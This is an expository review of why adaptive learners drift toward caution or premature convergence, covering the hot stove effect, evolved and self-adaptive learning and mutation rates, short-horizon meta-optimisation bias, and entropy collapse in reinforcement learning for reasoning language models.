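Many learners do not avoid a disappointing option completely. An animal that searches for one kind of plant still comes across another, and a firm that prefers graduates of one university hires some from elsewhere when it cannot fill its posts. Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains in such cases.

In his main example, a learner takes two samples of an option whose payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner takes ten more samples if the average of those two is positive but only one more if it is negative, and then averages all the samples. Across many learners, the mean of these final averages is −0.141, and 58.7% of them are negative.

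The reason is the weight that the first two samples keep. If they average +1, ten more samples dilute them, and the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, a single extra sample hardly dilutes them, and the expected final average is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally common, but bad starts last longer. With k first samples, h further samples after a good start, l after a bad one and a standard deviation of σ, the expected error is

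−σ·√k·(h − l) / [√(2π)·(k + l)·(k + h)].

The error is proportional to the spread of the payoffs, so the learner underrates riskier options more. If the learner instead samples more after a bad start, it overrates the option on average. For example, an inspector who rechecks a product only when the first results are poor will on average overrate it.

Denrell proves that the average is too low for any payoff distribution whenever a better first impression leads to a larger second sample. Giving more weight to recent payoffs does not remove this bias. The bias shrinks as samples accumulate, but a learner that avoids the option completely never corrects its error.

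Denrell shows that using Bayes' rule, which takes sample size into account, solves the problem only on average. Suppose the true values of the options are normally distributed around 0 with a variance of 1, and the Bayesian learner uses the same plan of two samples followed by ten or one. The average belief over all learners is exactly 0, but 53.4% of them end with a negative belief when the variance of the payoffs is 1, and 57.7% when it is 5.

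Most learners end up pessimistic even though they have made no mistake in their reasoning. The pessimists have seen less evidence and hold milder beliefs than the optimists, so the two groups' beliefs balance despite the difference in numbers.

Denrell therefore warns against assuming that a negative belief comes from prejudice or faulty reasoning. For example, people who wrongly distrust others avoid them, and so never see the evidence that would change their minds. *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of the research, also cites Dittmar and Duchin's study of company executives. Executives who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later held less debt and invested less. This result fits the theory, but it would also appear if the shocks had made these executives more afraid of risk or taught them something true about debt.

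### How fast learning and consistent choice produce caution

The keep-or-leave learner never returns to an option that it has abandoned. Psychologists more often model a learner that always has some chance of trying either option, although programs trained by policy gradients can reduce that chance almost to zero as they learn. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, use a standard model of this kind. After each risky choice, the learner updates its estimate Q of the risky option:

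new Q = (1 − α)·Q + α·payoff.

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the latest payoff. In their basic task, the safe option pays 1, and the risky one has normally distributed payoffs with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1. Once the learner knows what the safe option pays, it chooses the risky one with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q − 1))).

The choice sensitivity β determines how strongly the learner's estimates affect its choices. At β = 0, the learner chooses at random, and at a very high β it almost always takes the option with the higher estimate.

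For these payoffs, the learner prefers the safe option in the long run if α(β + 1) is greater than 2. Denrell derived the general condition in 2007, and it follows from how long the learner spends at each estimate. After a risky choice that leaves the estimate at Q, the learner waits an average of 1/P = 1 + e^(−β(Q − 1)) trials before its next risky choice, so a low estimate lasts much longer than a high one.

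The long-run share of risky choices is 1 divided by the average wait. It is below one half if e^(−β(Q − 1)), averaged over the estimates that follow risky choices, is greater than 1. Those estimates are normally distributed around 1.5 with variance α/(2 − α), so the average is

exp[−β/2 + β²·α / (2(2 − α))].

This is greater than 1 when αβ is greater than 2 − α, which is the same as α(β + 1) > 2.

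With β = 7, the formula gives a long-run share for the better, risky option of 90% when α = 0.1 but below 1% when α = 0.5. The faster learner's estimate of the risky option swings widely, and if it falls to 0, the learner takes about 1,100 trials on average to try that option again.

The threshold of 2 applies only to these payoffs. If the risky option's mean were also 1, then for any positive α and β the average in the formula would be greater than 1, and the learner would favour the safe option.

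### When other people's choices bring a learner back

Toyokawa and Gaissmaier studied whether learners in a group could escape this bias by copying each other. They explained why copying a cautious majority need not make everyone more cautious, using a simplified model of a population in which people move between the two options.

In the model, a share e of the people who take the risky option have a good experience and prefer it afterwards, while the rest come to prefer the safe option. At each step, people choose the option they prefer at a high rate and the other at a low rate. People who are at the safe option and prefer it leave only at the low rate, so the paper calls this state a "dead end".

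With rates of 0.7 and 0.2, most of the population ends up at the safe option unless e exceeds 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2), or about 0.78. Even if 70% of risky choices turn out well, 56% of people settle on the safe option.

Suppose that a quarter of each person's choice depends on how common each option is in the group. When 44% of the group take the risky option, the rate at which people leave the dead end rises from 0.2 to 0.26, because the group, though mostly cautious, takes the risky option more often than a disappointed individual would alone. As more people return and have good experiences, the group becomes less cautious. By the model's equations, the share at the risky option rises from 44% to about 50%.

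Stronger copying can have a larger effect, but it also brings back the danger of herding. If people follow the majority disproportionately and give it a lot of weight, the population has two stable states, one mostly safe and one mostly risky. Which one it reaches depends on where it starts, just as the outcome in Arthur's urn depends on which colour starts with a lead.

To test the idea, Toyokawa and Gaissmaier ran online experiments with 585 people, of whom 185 worked alone and 400 in groups of two to eight. A risky option paid more on average than the safe ones in three of the four tasks and less in the fourth. They then estimated each person's learning rate, choice sensitivity and tendency to copy.

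In the three tasks where the risky options were better on average, people with a higher α(β + 1) took fewer risks, as the theory predicts. Group members who copied more took more risks in all four tasks, including the fourth, where taking risks was a disadvantage. But copying had an average weight of only about 0.1, so its effect was too weak to reverse the bias, and most people still favoured the safe options. Learning was slow, and α(β + 1) averaged 0.8 for people working alone and 1.1 for those in groups, so many people were not very prone to the bias.

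The evidence that the group rescues learners is therefore indirect. It comes from differences in estimated parameters between people and from simulations of the fitted model, which predicted more risk taking in groups. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier suggest that changing environments, in which people learn faster and copy more, would give a stronger test.

### Risks that improve and risks that get worse

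Full feedback would remove learned caution if selective feedback were its only cause. Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022) tested this in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* with 525 online participants who each made 100 choices. The safe option always paid 250 points, and the risky option paid 500 or nothing. The chance of 500 rose by one percentage point per trial from 1% to 100% for one group, fell from 100% for another, and stayed at 50% for a third.

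The better option changed halfway through for the first two groups. Participants facing an improving risk had to give up the safe option, and those facing a worsening risk had to return to it. With partial feedback, the hot stove effect should slow only the switch to the risky option, because people who avoid that option cannot see it improve. With full feedback, everyone sees both payoffs, so the two switches should be equally easy.

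| Feedback | Better option chosen in second half, improving risk | Better option chosen in second half, worsening risk | Difference | Safe minus risky choices when the chance stayed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | 44% | 67% | 23 points | 24 points |
| Full | 52% | 64% | 12 points | 12 points |

Full feedback, which showed participants every payoff, roughly halved the difference between the two directions. Even so, participants whose risky option was improving did not choose it more than half of the time until after trial 75. Konstantinidis and colleagues conclude that the hot stove effect cannot be the only cause. They point to a tendency to stick with early impressions, which seems stronger when a poor option improves than when a good one gets worse.

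A constant bias towards the safe option may be a simpler explanation for the difference between the two directions. It would help participants who had to return to the safe option and hinder those who had to leave it. The last column of the table shows that participants chose the safe option more often even when the risky one stayed equal in value, and the size of this bias nearly matches the difference between the two directions. On this reading, about half of the bias came from missing information and the rest from an ordinary preference for certainty. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the last column covers all 100 trials and the other figures cover only the second half.

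The experiment also suggests that learning slowly is not always best. Under both kinds of feedback, participants who chose well in the last 30 trials had higher estimated learning rates than those who did not. A high learning rate makes a learner overreact to bad luck in a stable environment, but in a changing one it helps the learner notice that an option has changed, as long as it still sees that option's outcomes.

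### Learning rates shaped by evolution

A learning rate is a setting that natural selection can adjust over generations. In *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, Homma and Takezawa (2024) simulated this with agents that repeatedly chose between two options, one with more variable payoffs than the other. Each agent inherited a choice sensitivity and two learning rates, one for payoffs better than expected and one for payoffs worse than expected.

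Unequal learning rates distort an agent's estimates. The gamble that pays 0 or 2 with equal chance is worth 1 on average. If an agent learns at a rate of 0.4 from good surprises and 0.1 from bad ones, its estimate of the gamble fluctuates around 1.6. If the rates are swapped, the estimate fluctuates around 0.4. The first agent will tend to accept risks and the second to avoid them. Homma and Takezawa cite a 2012 study by Niv and colleagues that found this relation in people.

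When the agents faced a single task for 5,000 generations, they evolved the bias that suited it, with few exceptions. Their learning rate for bad surprises evolved to between 0.63 and 0.93 where the safer option gave more reward, and fell below 0.25 in most tasks where the riskier option did.

The simulations with several tasks are more informative, because an agent could not inherit the right answer for all of them. Each agent had to learn four tasks of 500 trials. If even one of the four rewarded risk taking, the learning rate for good surprises evolved to be higher on average than the rate for bad ones. These mildly optimistic agents still learned to choose the safer option where it gave more reward.

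A likely reason is that agents see payoffs only from the options they choose. An agent that wrongly favours a risky option keeps choosing it and sees its poor payoffs, while one that wrongly avoids it learns nothing more about it. Optimism is therefore the less harmful mistake, at least when the options differ clearly. If the safer option is only slightly better, an agent with unequal learning rates might keep overrating the risky one however often it tries it.

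Choice sensitivity also evolved. In tasks where the risky option was better and payoffs were mostly positive, selection favoured agents with lower sensitivity, which chose more randomly. An agent with high sensitivity that tried the safer option first would get a small positive payoff and keep choosing that option, never learning that the risky one was better. Homma and Takezawa found that the more random agents did better because they were less likely to get stuck this way, even though they sometimes passed over the option they rated higher.

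## Mutation and learning rates that adjust themselves too low

In Homma and Takezawa's simulations, agents made hundreds of choices before selection acted on their learning rates. Many self-tuning loops evaluate a setting much sooner, after one generation or a few training steps. This is a particular problem for settings that control how much an agent changes at a time, because large changes often do harm at first and help only later, if at all.

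In evolutionary search, a program keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the better ones with random changes (mutations), and discards the worse ones. Someone normally has to choose the mutation rate. In self-adaptive mutation, each candidate carries its own rate, which its offspring inherit with a small random change. Selection then serves as the update rule, because a rate spreads if the candidates that carry it leave more descendants.

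### Digital organisms that stopped adapting

*Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) tested whether this process finds the best rate. The experiments used Avida, a simulated world in which small computer programs copy themselves and compete for space. Each run began with 3,600 identical organisms with genomes of 100 instructions, and each offspring replaced a random organism. Organisms that evolved to perform certain logic operations ran faster and so reproduced sooner.

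Clune and colleagues first did 50 runs at each of 15 fixed mutation rates between 0.00001 and 10 mutations per genome per generation. After about 15,000 generations, populations with a rate of 4.64 had the highest fitness (expected growth rate relative to the ancestor). The researchers then let the rate evolve, starting either above or below this optimum.

| Mutation rate | Mean final fitness (powers of ten) |
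|---|---|
| Fixed at 4.64 | 14.45 |
| Evolving, starting at 10 | 4.61 |
| Evolving, starting at 0.001 | 1.23 |

In the populations that started at 10, the mutation rate fell past the best value. In those that started at 0.001, it rose for a while but stayed more than a hundred times too low. Clune and colleagues also found suboptimal rates when they changed the ancestor, the number of rewarded operations, the stability of the environment and how the rate itself mutated.

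The fixed-rate runs suggest why. Before generation 50, the lowest rate gave the highest fitness. A rate of 2.2 did best from then until about generation 230, and a rate of 4.64 took the lead only after that. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and at a rate of 4.64 only about one offspring in a hundred is an exact copy of its parent. A lineage that never mutates avoids this harm and has no disadvantage until a competitor finds an improvement.

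In direct contests, organisms that never mutated drove those with a mutation rate of 4.64 extinct in all 50 runs, each time in fewer than 40 generations. Organisms with rates of 1 and 2.15 also beat those with a rate of 4.64 in every run, within 800 generations. A mutation rate of zero is a degenerate setting because organisms that never mutate cannot adapt at all.

### Valleys between good solutions

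Clune and colleagues suspected that the cause was a rugged fitness landscape, where reaching a better genome means passing through worse ones. To test this, they built a much simpler world where each genome had ten letters, each A or B, and fitness depended only on how many of each it contained. The favoured letter changed every 300 generations, so there was always something to adapt to. The researchers could add a fitness valley by giving the lowest fitness to genomes with intermediate counts.

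When the fitness landscape had no valley or a narrow one, the mutation rate evolved to nearly the best value, and the populations did slightly better than those with the best fixed rate. As the valley widened, the best fixed rate rose but the evolved rate fell, ending orders of magnitude too low.

Another experiment suggests that mutation rates evolve too low because useful mutations take time to appear. Clune and colleagues tested a rate of 0.24 against a rate of 0.06 in a world with a wide valley, where 0.24 was the best rate. When all the organisms started on the lower peak, the better rate took over the population in 149 of 250 runs and the lower rate in 24. When one organism with the better rate started on the far side of the valley, which removed the wait for a useful mutation, the better rate took over in 242 runs and the lower rate in none.

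The fall in the mutation rate reinforces itself. Suppose crossing a valley takes three particular mutations in the same offspring. Halving the mutation rate then cuts the chance of a crossing to about an eighth, so the population waits longer and a still lower rate has more time to spread. This is a form of selective feedback, because a population with a low mutation rate produces few of the successful mutants that would favour a higher one. Varying how often the rate itself mutated, over four orders of magnitude, changed how fast it fell but not its final value.

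But low rates are not inevitable. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes simulations by Earl and Deem in which selection favoured larger genetic changes when the environment shifted faster or further. Dang and Lehre found in a mathematical analysis that a self-adaptive algorithm for discrete problems can fine-tune its own mutation rate. Gerrish and colleagues predicted that mutation rates would keep rising until the population went extinct, but Clune and colleagues think this prediction assumes a smooth fitness landscape. Clune and colleagues also conclude that a high fixed rate will often do better than a self-adaptive one on complex problems, although the right rate will differ from problem to problem.

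### Rechenberg's one-fifth rule

Ingo Rechenberg's one-fifth success rule, from the 1960s, adjusts the size of mutations by an explicit formula. In its simplest setting, the search adds a random step to its one current solution and keeps the result only if it is better. The rule lengthens the typical step if more than a fifth of recent trials succeed and shortens it if fewer do.

This is a target-rate rule. One version multiplies the step size by 1.52 after a success and by 0.9 after a failure, so one success cancels four failures. It is the up-and-down rule applied to the logarithm of the step size.

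The rule works well when shorter steps succeed more often. Suppose the search is at a distance R from the lowest point of a round bowl in n dimensions, and each coordinate of a step has standard deviation σ. The squared length of the step is about nσ², so the step brings the search closer only if it moves more than nσ²/(2R) towards the centre. For large n, the probability of this is about

Φ(−nσ/(2R)),

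where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The probability equals one fifth when σ is about 1.68·R/n. The rule therefore keeps the step size roughly proportional to the remaining distance, and the distance shrinks by a steady percentage per trial. A target of one fifth gives about 93% of the fastest possible progress on this bowl, which would need a success rate of 27%.

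If the step size stayed fixed, the success rate would drop from 20% to about 5% by the time the search had covered half the distance, and the search would soon almost stop. *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* (2017) notes that algorithms without step-size control can be as slow as pure random search. The steady shrinking of the distance, known as linear convergence, also occurs on other functions. *Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions* (Auger and Hansen, 2013) studies it for a wider class.

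### Stuck at a local optimum

The rule fails when shorter steps don't help. At a local optimum, every nearby solution is worse than the current one, so the search can improve only by jumping to a better region further away. The rule shortens the step after each failed jump, which makes the next jump less likely to reach that region.

Suppose steps are normally distributed, the step size starts at 1, and the only better solutions lie 2 to 3 units to the right of the current one. The first step has a 2.1% chance of landing there. If the step size never changed, the search would find a better solution after 47 trials on average. If every failure multiplies the step size by 0.9, the chance drops to 1.3% on the second trial and below 0.01% on the seventh, and the search has only a 4.5% chance of ever finding a better solution.

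*Self-Adaptive Mutations May Lead to Premature Convergence* (Rudolph, 2001) proves that, in any number of dimensions, a search that shrinks its step size after each failure can stay stuck at a local optimum forever. If qₖ is the chance of escape on trial k, the chance of never escaping is the product of all the factors (1 − qₖ). This product is above zero if every qₖ is below 1 and the sum of the qₖ is finite. The sum is finite because the step size shrinks by a constant factor with each failure, which makes qₖ fall quickly enough. This holds even for steps drawn from the Cauchy distribution, which produces very long jumps far more often than the normal distribution does.

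One remedy Rudolph considered is to shrink the search's steps more slowly, for example in proportion to 1/k for Cauchy steps in one dimension. The chances of escape then add up to infinity, so the search eventually escapes, but it refines a good solution very slowly. He thought it might be better to keep the usual rule and add an occasional trial from a distribution of fixed width.

The success rate can also be low because many steps are forbidden. Kramer (2008), in *Premature Convergence in Constrained Continuous Search Spaces*, traces stalled searches to the low chance of success near the boundary of the permitted region, where the best solution often lies. For example, suppose a two-dimensional search is on the boundary and the directions that are both permitted and better span only 40 degrees. One step in nine then succeeds, however short the steps are, so the rule shortens them even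 though better solutions are nearby.

### Learning rates tuned on near-term loss

A neural network learns by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, which measures its errors. The learning rate determines how far the weights move at each step. In meta-gradient tuning, a program calculates how a slight change in the learning rate would affect the loss some steps later, and moves the rate in the direction that lowers that loss. The horizon is how many steps ahead the loss is calculated.

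Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, showed that a short horizon can make the learning rate far too low. They analysed a model in which the expected loss is

½·Σ hᵢ·(θᵢ² + σᵢ²).

Here θᵢ is the error in direction i, hᵢ is the curvature, or how steeply the loss rises in that direction, and σᵢ² is the variance of the noise. With learning rate α, one step of training changes the average of θᵢ² from Aᵢ to

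(1 − αhᵢ)²·Aᵢ + α²hᵢ²σᵢ².

The first term is the old error that remains, and the second is new error from noise. Choosing α to make the expected loss as low as possible after a single step gives

α = Σ hᵢ²·Aᵢ / Σ hᵢ³·(Aᵢ + σᵢ²).

Steep directions dominate both sums because of the powers of h. Once the error in the steep directions is small, the numerator is small too, but the noise keeps the denominator large. The formula therefore gives a low learning rate, even if the error in the flat directions is still large.

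An invented example with two directions shows the harm. The steep direction has curvature 1, noise variance 1 and an initial error of 1. The flat direction has curvature 0.01, no noise and an initial error of 10. Each contributes 0.5 to the initial loss, excluding the constant part that training can't remove.

| Schedule | Loss after 10 steps | Loss after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Best rate for the next step, recalculated each time | 0.53 | 0.42 |
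| Rate of 1 for 250 steps, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on | 0.91 | 0.013 |

The short-sighted schedule lowers the learning rate from about 0.5 to about 0.02 by step 100. It quickly removes the error in the steep direction, but after 300 steps the error in the flat direction has fallen only from 10 to about 9. The other schedule keeps the rate high enough to make progress in the flat direction, despite the noise this causes in the steep one, and then lowers the rate to remove the noise. It eventually does better, although the short-sighted schedule is ahead after ten steps.

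Wu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 1,000 directions and also tuned momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. After 250 steps, the expected loss was 63.86 with settings chosen to minimise the loss one step ahead, 42.19 with the best fixed settings, and 4.25 with a schedule chosen to minimise the loss at step 250.

The bias arises only when there is both noise and unequal curvature. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the short-sighted schedule matched the best one when there was no noise. If every direction has the same curvature and noise, and training uses no momentum, the best rate for the next step is also the best in the long run. Wu and colleagues therefore suggested reducing the noise with larger batches of data, or rescaling the problem to even out its curvature.

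They found the same bias in real networks. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, they fitted schedules for horizons of 100 to 20,000 steps. After 20,000 training steps, the schedule fitted to 100 steps gave a loss more than a thousand times that of the schedule fitted to 20,000. When they adjusted the rate during training with a horizon of 5 steps, it quickly fell to very small values from every starting point, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

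Removing noise only from the forecast did not help. When the program used the same batch of examples for every step of the forecast, it chose learning rates so high that training became unstable. Wu and colleagues also warned that a better tuning algorithm could make training worse, because it would optimise the misleading short-term objective more thoroughly.

### Longer horizons and their instabilities

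Wu and colleagues explained that researchers used short horizons because each adjustment required simulating the training steps ahead. More recent work has made longer horizons practical. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues calculate gradients through an entire training run. They save memory by storing only some of the run's intermediate states and recomputing the rest.

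With ordinary training procedures, these gradients were often infinite and generally useless for tuning. Engstrom and colleagues found that small changes to the settings could change the trained model erratically. They smoothed this response with modifications such as wider networks and scaled-down outputs, which slightly reduced accuracy.

With these changes, 50 rounds of tuning turned a constant learning rate into a schedule that performed as well on CIFAR-10 as the best of more than 1,000 schedules from a grid search. This suggests that a full horizon can remove the bias, at least for a small image classifier. But each round needs a complete training run, so this method can't correct the learning rate of a model that will be trained only once. Engstrom and colleagues advise against using it for a handful of settings that a grid search can handle.

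Researchers also use meta-gradients to train learned optimisers, which are small neural networks that decide every weight change in another network, rather than just tuning one learning rate. They usually calculate these meta-gradients over short segments of training. *Celo2* (2026) explains that such estimates would be biased if they ignored how a change affects later training, and describes a method that corrects this by continuing from one segment to the next without restarting.

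Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, found that even with that correction, learned optimisers got too little practice at late stages of training, because each new practice run started from the beginning. They saved the state at which a run had reached its lowest loss and started 80% of later runs from a saved state. On its own, this made learning unstable, because an untrained optimiser's errors build up over a long run, which made the meta-gradients larger and noisier.

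Huang and colleagues stabilised the process by having the learned optimiser first imitate a standard one, such as AdamW, and then gradually letting it act alone. The table gives the accuracy of two image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Small_fc and Celo2 are two designs of learned optimiser.

| Optimiser | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Small_fc, usual method | 65.3% | 32.1% |
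| Small_fc, gradually longer runs with some imitation | 71.9% | 67.7% |
| Small_fc, new method | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2, usual method | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2, new method | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| AdamW, designed by hand | 75.8% | 74.0% |

The longer horizon explains only part of the improvement. In a language-model test, imitation without saved states already improved small_fc substantially. Adding saved states improved it further, and the advantage grew later in training. Celo2, which started out much stronger, gained only a little on these image tasks.

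Population-based training adjusts settings by selection instead of gradients, much like self-adaptive mutation. It trains many agents at once and periodically replaces the worst agents with copies of the best, slightly altering the copies' settings. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes this as a fast process that trains the weights and a slow one that changes the settings. The time between rounds of selection serves as the horizon.

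*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger et al., 2025) describes how frequent selection can drive learning rates and exploration down. An agent with a lower learning rate soon scores better because it refines what it already does, so its copies replace agents that might have found something better later. Longer intervals between selections weaken this bias, but they keep poor agents longer and make the method more like a random search.

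Doulazmi and colleagues address this by using several horizons at once. They divide 32 agents into four groups, with selection every million steps in the fastest and every 50 million in the slowest. A weak agent in a faster group can copy both the weights and the settings of a better agent in a slower group. Slower groups can copy only weights from faster ones, which keeps out settings chosen for quick results.

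In simulated movement tasks, this gave higher long-run rewards than ordinary population-based training. Better settings may not explain all the improvement, because Doulazmi and colleagues also found that frequent copying can make a population too uniform to keep improving, even when nobody tunes any settings.

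## Exploration in reinforcement learning: collapse and automatic control

Frequent selection can lower exploration across a population of agents. A single agent can also stop exploring by repeating whatever earned a reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

Policy entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads those probabilities. If the agent chooses action i with probability pᵢ, the entropy is

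H = −Σ pᵢ·ln pᵢ.

With two actions, the policy's entropy is 0.69 nats when they are equally likely, 0.33 when the split is 90 to 10, and 0.06 when it is 99 to 1. At zero entropy, the agent always takes the same action, so it cannot discover that another one is better.

A policy gradient method changes the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward. It estimates this direction from the actions the agent has just taken. Each of those actions becomes more likely if its reward is above a reference level, called the baseline, and less likely if it is below.

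### How a rewarded mistake becomes permanent

Suppose the better of two actions always pays 2 and the worse always pays 1. A parameter θ sets the probability of the better action, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). A fast variant called natural policy gradient divides each step by the probability of the action taken. With step size α and baseline b, the update is

- after the better action, θ rises by α·(2 − b)/p
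- after the worse action, θ falls by α·(1 − b)/(1 − p).

Without a baseline (b = 0), an action becomes more likely each time the agent chooses it. The table shows a learner with α = 0.5 that starts at p = 50% and happens to choose the worse action five times.

| Trial | Chance of better action before | Change in θ | Chance of better action after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −1.00 | 27% |
| 2 | 27% | −0.68 | 16% |
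| 3 | 16% | −0.59 | 9% |
| 4 | 9% | −0.55 | 6% |
| 5 | 6% | −0.53 | 3% |

About 26% of learners have such a start, and about 24% never choose the better action. As in Rudolph's stuck searches, the chance of escape shrinks so fast with each trial that the learner may never escape, even without the bad outcome that the hot stove effect requires.

The average change in θ poorly predicts what an individual learner will do. After the fifth trial, θ has a 97% chance of falling by another 0.52 and a 3% chance of rising by 30. The average change is +0.5, which favours the better action, and it is the same at every value of p. But learners that never make the large jump don't benefit from it. The usual convergence results assume that the variance of the updates is bounded, but here it grows without limit as p approaches zero.

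Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) proved in *Beyond variance reduction* that natural policy gradient can lock onto the worse action in this way. Their rewards of 1 and 0 with a baseline of −1 give the same updates as in the example. In 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs ended on the worse action, from the smallest step size to the largest.

Plain policy gradient is safer because its steps shrink as the policy becomes more certain. After the worse action, θ falls by only α·p, so the five trials in the table would leave the chance of the better action at 27% instead of 3%. If the bad run continued for t trials, that chance would fall roughly as 2/t. This is slow enough that the learner eventually tries the better action again. Chung and colleagues proved that plain policy gradient converges to the better action in this problem, but found that it could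 stay near the worse one for a long time.

A suitable baseline also solves the problem. With b = 1.5, the worse action earns less than the baseline, so choosing it lowers its probability, and updates after either action raise θ. Any baseline between 1 and 2 has this effect. A designer who does not know the rewards can use the average reward under the current policy, which always lies between the two rewards. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that natural policy gradient with this baseline converges to the best policy. The variance of the updates is still unbounded, so the paper attributes the convergence to less aggressive updates rather than lower variance.

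The baseline with the least variance can let an agent settle on a suboptimal action, though researchers had mostly valued baselines for reducing variance. Chung and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions that pay 1, 0.7 and 0. The minimum-variance baseline can fall below 0.7. Choosing the second-best action then reinforces that action, and some runs converge to it. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 has more variance but leads to the best action with probability 1.

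They saw a similar pattern in a simulated building with four rooms, where the most valuable goal was in the furthest room. Entropy fell faster with lower baselines. With the lowest baseline, the agent settled on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. With higher baselines, entropy stayed higher and the agent earned more reward, but its policy did not fully converge to the best one.

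Their other remedy breaks the loop between the policy and its data. The agent sometimes chooses actions from a separate distribution that gives every action a minimum probability, and the update corrects for the difference between that distribution and the policy. The learner then converges to the best action with any bounded baseline, provided this minimum probability falls more slowly than 1/√t.

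### Entropy collapse in reasoning models

A language model is also a policy, whose situation is the text so far and whose action is the next token (a word or part of a word). In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model answers math or programming problems, and a program checks the answers and rewards correct ones. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each problem. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The group average is a baseline that keeps the algorithm from reinforcing wrong answers merely because the model produced them.

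Entropy still collapses early in training. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without measures to preserve entropy. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

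They found that a simple formula fitted accuracy R against entropy H in these runs:

R = −a·e^H + b.

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, for example, accuracy rises from 30% to 48% as entropy falls from 0.7 to 0.1, and it cannot exceed b − a, or 50%. For the Qwen2.5 family of models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

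They describe this as the model trading entropy for reward. But entropy and accuracy would also follow a smooth curve if the same training process changed both and neither affected the other. Tests of the remedies are better evidence of causation because they change entropy deliberately.

### Why confident success lowers entropy

The theoretical part of the paper explains the fall by a covariance. For a small step η of natural policy gradient, the change in entropy in a given situation is approximately

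−η·Cov(log π(a), A(a)),

where π(a) is the probability of action a, A(a) is its advantage, and the covariance weights actions by their probability. Entropy falls when likely actions have high advantages and rises when unlikely ones do.

Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2, with rewards of 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so the advantages are 0.2 and −0.8, and the covariance between log-probability and advantage is 0.22. A step of 0.1 lowers the entropy from 0.500 to 0.478. If the right token had a probability of 0.2 instead, the same step would raise the entropy by about the same amount.

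A model that is usually right therefore becomes more certain as it learns, making its correct answers even more likely. In a 7-billion-parameter model, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training, closely followed the fall in entropy, and was larger for easier problems. Their derivation assumes that the policy is a table with separate parameters for each situation, unlike a neural network, but it still predicts the direction of entropy change well. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared successive saved versions of models and found that the covariance predicted the direction of change in 95.5% of cases, excluding a failed run.

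The update rule also affects entropy. GRPO usually limits how far a token's probability can move before an update stops counting, often to 20% in either direction. A token at 1% can then rise only to 1.2%, while one at 80% can rise to 96%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that the limit on increases lowers entropy and the limit on decreases raises it. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) finds that tokens that lower entropy consistently outweigh those that raise it, and proposes rescaling the two kinds of update to balance them.

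Near the limit, the training signal disappears. If a model solves a problem 99% of the time, there is a 92% chance that eight sampled answers are all correct, which makes every advantage zero. If it succeeds only 1% of the time, there is the same chance that all eight are wrong, and the advantages are again zero. The second case is a severe form of selective feedback, because the model rarely produces the correct answers it needs to learn from.

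### Slowing the collapse

The traditional remedy is to add an entropy bonus to the training objective. When Cui and colleagues tried this, weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and a weight of 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy. They also tried penalising the model for moving away from its original version, which stabilised entropy but reduced accuracy.

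*PAEC* (2026) argues that a uniform bonus is inefficient because it can shift probability to unlikely tokens that make no sense in context. For example, if a token has probability 1, moving 1% of that probability evenly to 100,000 others raises the entropy by 0.17. Doing this at every position would put about ten random tokens in a 1,000-token answer. *PAEC* therefore controls entropy at selected positions and applies a penalty only when entropy there falls below a threshold.

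Cui and colleagues instead restricted the updates that lower entropy most. They calculated each token's contribution to the covariance and found that the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 across all tokens. Their first method, Clip-Cov, randomly picks a few high-covariance tokens and excludes them from the update. The second, KL-Cov, penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems, and separately on the AIME 2024 competition.

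| Training method | 7B model, average | 32B model, average | 32B model, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% | 21.8% |
| GRPO with a higher limit on increases | 38.8% | 47.2% | 35.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% | 32.3% |
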